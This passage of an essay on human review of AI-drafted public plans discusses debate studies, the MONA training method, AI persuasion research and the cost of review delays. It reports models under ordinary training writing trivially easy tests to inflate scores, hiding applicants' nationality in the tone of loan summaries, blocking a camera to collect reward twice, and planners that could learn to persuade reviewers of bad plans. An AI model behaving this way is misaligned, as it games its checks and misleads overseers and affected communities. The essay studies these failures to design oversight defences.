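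Recchia and colleagues also re-examined an earlier experiment with better results and concluded that people had probably helped because they knew things the model did not, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. This is a problem for reviewers with no special knowledge. A parent who knows when her shift begins probably keeps her advantage for longer, because that fact isn't in any model's training data.

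Two AI critics who argue against each other may help human reviewers more than one AI adviser. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, before and after two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite sides in three short turns each. The share who chose correctly rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single AI adviser, which argued for whichever side the researchers assigned it, the share did not change significantly (about 51% before and 49% after).

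After the debate, people still answered more than 40% of the questions wrong, when guessing would get 50% wrong. The best method, a weighted vote combining several people's verdicts, reached 65.3% accuracy. Weaker AI models acting as judges did not improve in the same way, and some became less accurate. An agency therefore can't assume that a weaker AI model could replace the human reviewer in such a debate.

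Critics could also help by narrowing a dispute. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that weaker judges do better when AI systems reduce a complex disagreement to simple points the judges can verify. Two systems that disagree about a flood plan might trace the difference to the height of one stretch of wall, which a surveyor could then measure.

The AAAI conference on AI ran a test closer to real review when it tried out AI reviews of the papers submitted for 2026. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which respondents preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey is good evidence that the AI reviews are useful, but it didn't measure how many serious errors they missed.

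Reviewers who share an AI critic may also think more alike. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who read the same AI critique of a paper rated it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings are weak evidence, but the risk is easy to reduce. Reviewers can write down their own views before they see the critique, and the office can give different reviewers different critics.

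### Rewarding steps that people judge wise

Critics examine a plan after a system has produced it. Developers could also train the system so that it has less reason to produce plans that people can't follow. Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding some of its actions. Ordinarily, the system learns to maximise the total reward over all its steps, so it may learn to use an early step to make a later reward easier to get.

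Suppose that a planner first chooses how the district will measure success and then writes a bus plan. Its rewards, which are invented here, might be:

| Measure of success | Reward for choosing it | Reward for the plan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every child is home by 4:30 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1.4 |
| Every bus leaves the depot on time | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Ordinary training favours the second measure because the total is higher, although a bus can leave on time and still bring children home late.

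Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested an alternative at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimisation is short-sighted because the system considers only the reward for its current step. An overseer supplies the foresight by judging in advance how useful that step will be later:

reward for a step = immediate result + overseer's forecast of its later value

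In the bus example, the planner compares only 0.9 with 0.6 and chooses the stricter measure. It then writes the best plan it can under that measure. It gains nothing by choosing a measure that is easier to satisfy.

In one of the three experiments, which was very similar, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but trivially easy tests. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on proper tests. With MONA, its measured score was lower, but its programs were better.

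In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loans. The researchers built the data so that using nationality would increase the reward. After ordinary training, the model never mentioned nationality but conveyed it through the tone of its summaries. When a Welsh applicant earned slightly more than she spent, the model described her debt as very low compared with her income. It described an English applicant with identical finances as having very little disposable income. The model trained with MONA did not do this. The result supports the objection to Drexler about hidden reasons, since a reviewer who read either summary alone would see only an ordinary remark about money.

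The tests were small, two of them with only two steps, and Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems. It doesn't stop a system from gaining approval dishonestly in a single step, for example by flattering the overseer. It also requires approval to be based on a forecast rather than on what happened afterwards. When the researchers based approval on the loan decision that followed each summary, the hidden use of nationality returned.

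With this method, overseers may also reject good plans because they don't understand them. In 2016 the program AlphaGo played a move against the Go champion Lee Sedol that baffled top players and turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably not have approved it in advance. But public plans lack the exact score that Go has, so a flood plan that scores well for reasons nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit an error in the scoring formula. Giving up some brilliant plans seems reasonable when a mistake could destroy a village.

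### A planner that persuades its reviewers

If a system is rewarded for winning people's approval, it can earn more reward by making better plans or by arguing better for bad ones. AI models are already very good at arguing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) analysed 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a preprint first posted in June 2026 and later revised. The conversations in the first three experiments were about British policy issues and typically lasted 14 minutes.

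In the first two experiments, AI moved people's opinions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a neutral chat. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by about 8 points, and by about 10 after coaching against the AI. In a test with real money, AI raised donations to a charity by more than three times as much as professional fundraisers did.

The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people could hardly tell which partners had told them more falsehoods.

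The participants were online volunteers, and the researchers had instructed the AI to persuade them. A trained reviewer with 20 hours and access to the data should be harder to mislead. But Hackenburg and colleagues name people who audit AI systems among the possible targets, and a planner trained on reviewers' approval might learn to persuade them without being instructed to. The effects faded from about 13 points to 2 after five to ten months, but that would be too late for a reviewer who had already approved the demolition of a village.

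The experiment suggests a simple defence. An agency can limit the length of the planner's argument for its plan and prevent the planner from chatting with reviewers. This also saves reading time. The limit should not apply to the data, which reviewers need in full.

Independent critics are another defence, because the debate in Carro and colleagues' study improved people's judgement while a single adviser did not. The critic should come from a different developer where possible, and its reward should not depend on whether the plan goes ahead. A critic can still mislead people as skilfully as a planner can, so reviewers should check its claims.

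Reviewers are harder to persuade if they write down what would make them refuse a plan before they read it. For example, they might decide to refuse any plan that opens a school for medically fragile children before 8:00, then check the timetable itself for that condition. The planner should have no part in choosing the criteria, for the same reason that it should not set its own tests. A fixed list can't cover a harm that nobody foresaw, so reviewers also need the power to refuse for other reasons.

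The agency can also carry out the plan in stages and measure the results, as Drexler's small steps and independent monitors would allow. It might run a new bus network in one district for eight weeks and decide beforehand to stop if more than 2% of riders can no longer get to work. A planner can't change how many people miss their shifts by arguing, but it might influence how they are counted, so somebody independent should do the counting. In the third MONA experiment, for example, a simulated agent under ordinary training learned to block a camera so that it could collect its reward twice. The agency can use the results to decide whether to continue, but it should be cautious about using them to train the planner, because rewards based on outcomes can bring back the behaviour that MONA prevents.

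None of these experiments tested the defences together on a public plan. The defences probably work best while reviewers can still follow most of what the planner does. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study of four games in which every supervision method tested became less successful as the supervised system grew stronger.

### What a better critic cannot supply

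Carro and colleagues could count correct answers because each of their questions had one. Some questions about a plan also have correct answers. A good enough critic might settle how many deaths to expect under each of the estuary's flood plans. It could also find a cheaper wall that saves the village, which would help more than further argument.

If no such wall exists, someone has to decide whether saving 30 lives justifies losing 600 homes. A critic can show what each choice implies and expose bad arguments on both sides, but it can't consent for the villagers or give anyone the right to decide for them. People disagree about who has that right, but having the best critic isn't one of the usual grounds for it.

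Persuasion makes human review harder. An agency could have an AI talk to every villager for 14 minutes and then report that most of them support the plan. If most of that support disappeared within a year, the agency would have won a favourable poll without lasting consent. It would be fairer to give the villagers their own adviser and time to reflect before they answered.

Faster planning also uses up the time of affected people, which AI critics can't increase. If the invented office sends its eight most serious plans to consultation each week and allows six weeks for comments, the public will face

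8 × 6 = 48 consultations at once

Few people could follow even the major plans that concern them, so the office may have to issue fewer than its reviewers could handle.

### The cost of slow review

Delay can do harm too. Suppose that a new plan for ambulance stations would save 40 lives a year. A three-month review costs about 10 lives, so it has to prevent at least that much harm:

chance of a serious flaw × chance of finding it × lives the flaw would cost

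If the plan has a 10% chance of a flaw that would cost 100 lives, and reviewers would find it half the time, the review saves

0.10 × 0.50 × 100 = 5 lives

It would be better to go ahead without the review. But if the flaw would cost 400 lives, the review saves 20 and is worth the delay. The same reasoning applies to money. If a plan would save $1 million a week, a 30-week wait for review means $30 million in lost savings.

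The software company's experience gives some support to the case for speed. Although people reviewed a smaller share of the changes, He and colleagues found no rise in the share that programmers later reversed, but they caution that this measure misses many defects. Programmers can also test a change automatically and undo it in minutes. Planners can rarely do that with a bus network, and they can never do it with the demolition of a village.

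Delay is a stronger objection to queues than to review itself. One reviewer can do 20 hours of work within a week, a delay that would lead to less than one death in the ambulance example. A 30-week wait would lead to about 23. An office that wants to save lives should therefore sort plans by the harm that delay would cause as well as by their stakes, and move the ambulance plan to the front of the queue before it considers a shorter review. If a plan is urgent and easy to reverse, the office can approve it for 90 days and let the approval lapse unless someone completes the review.
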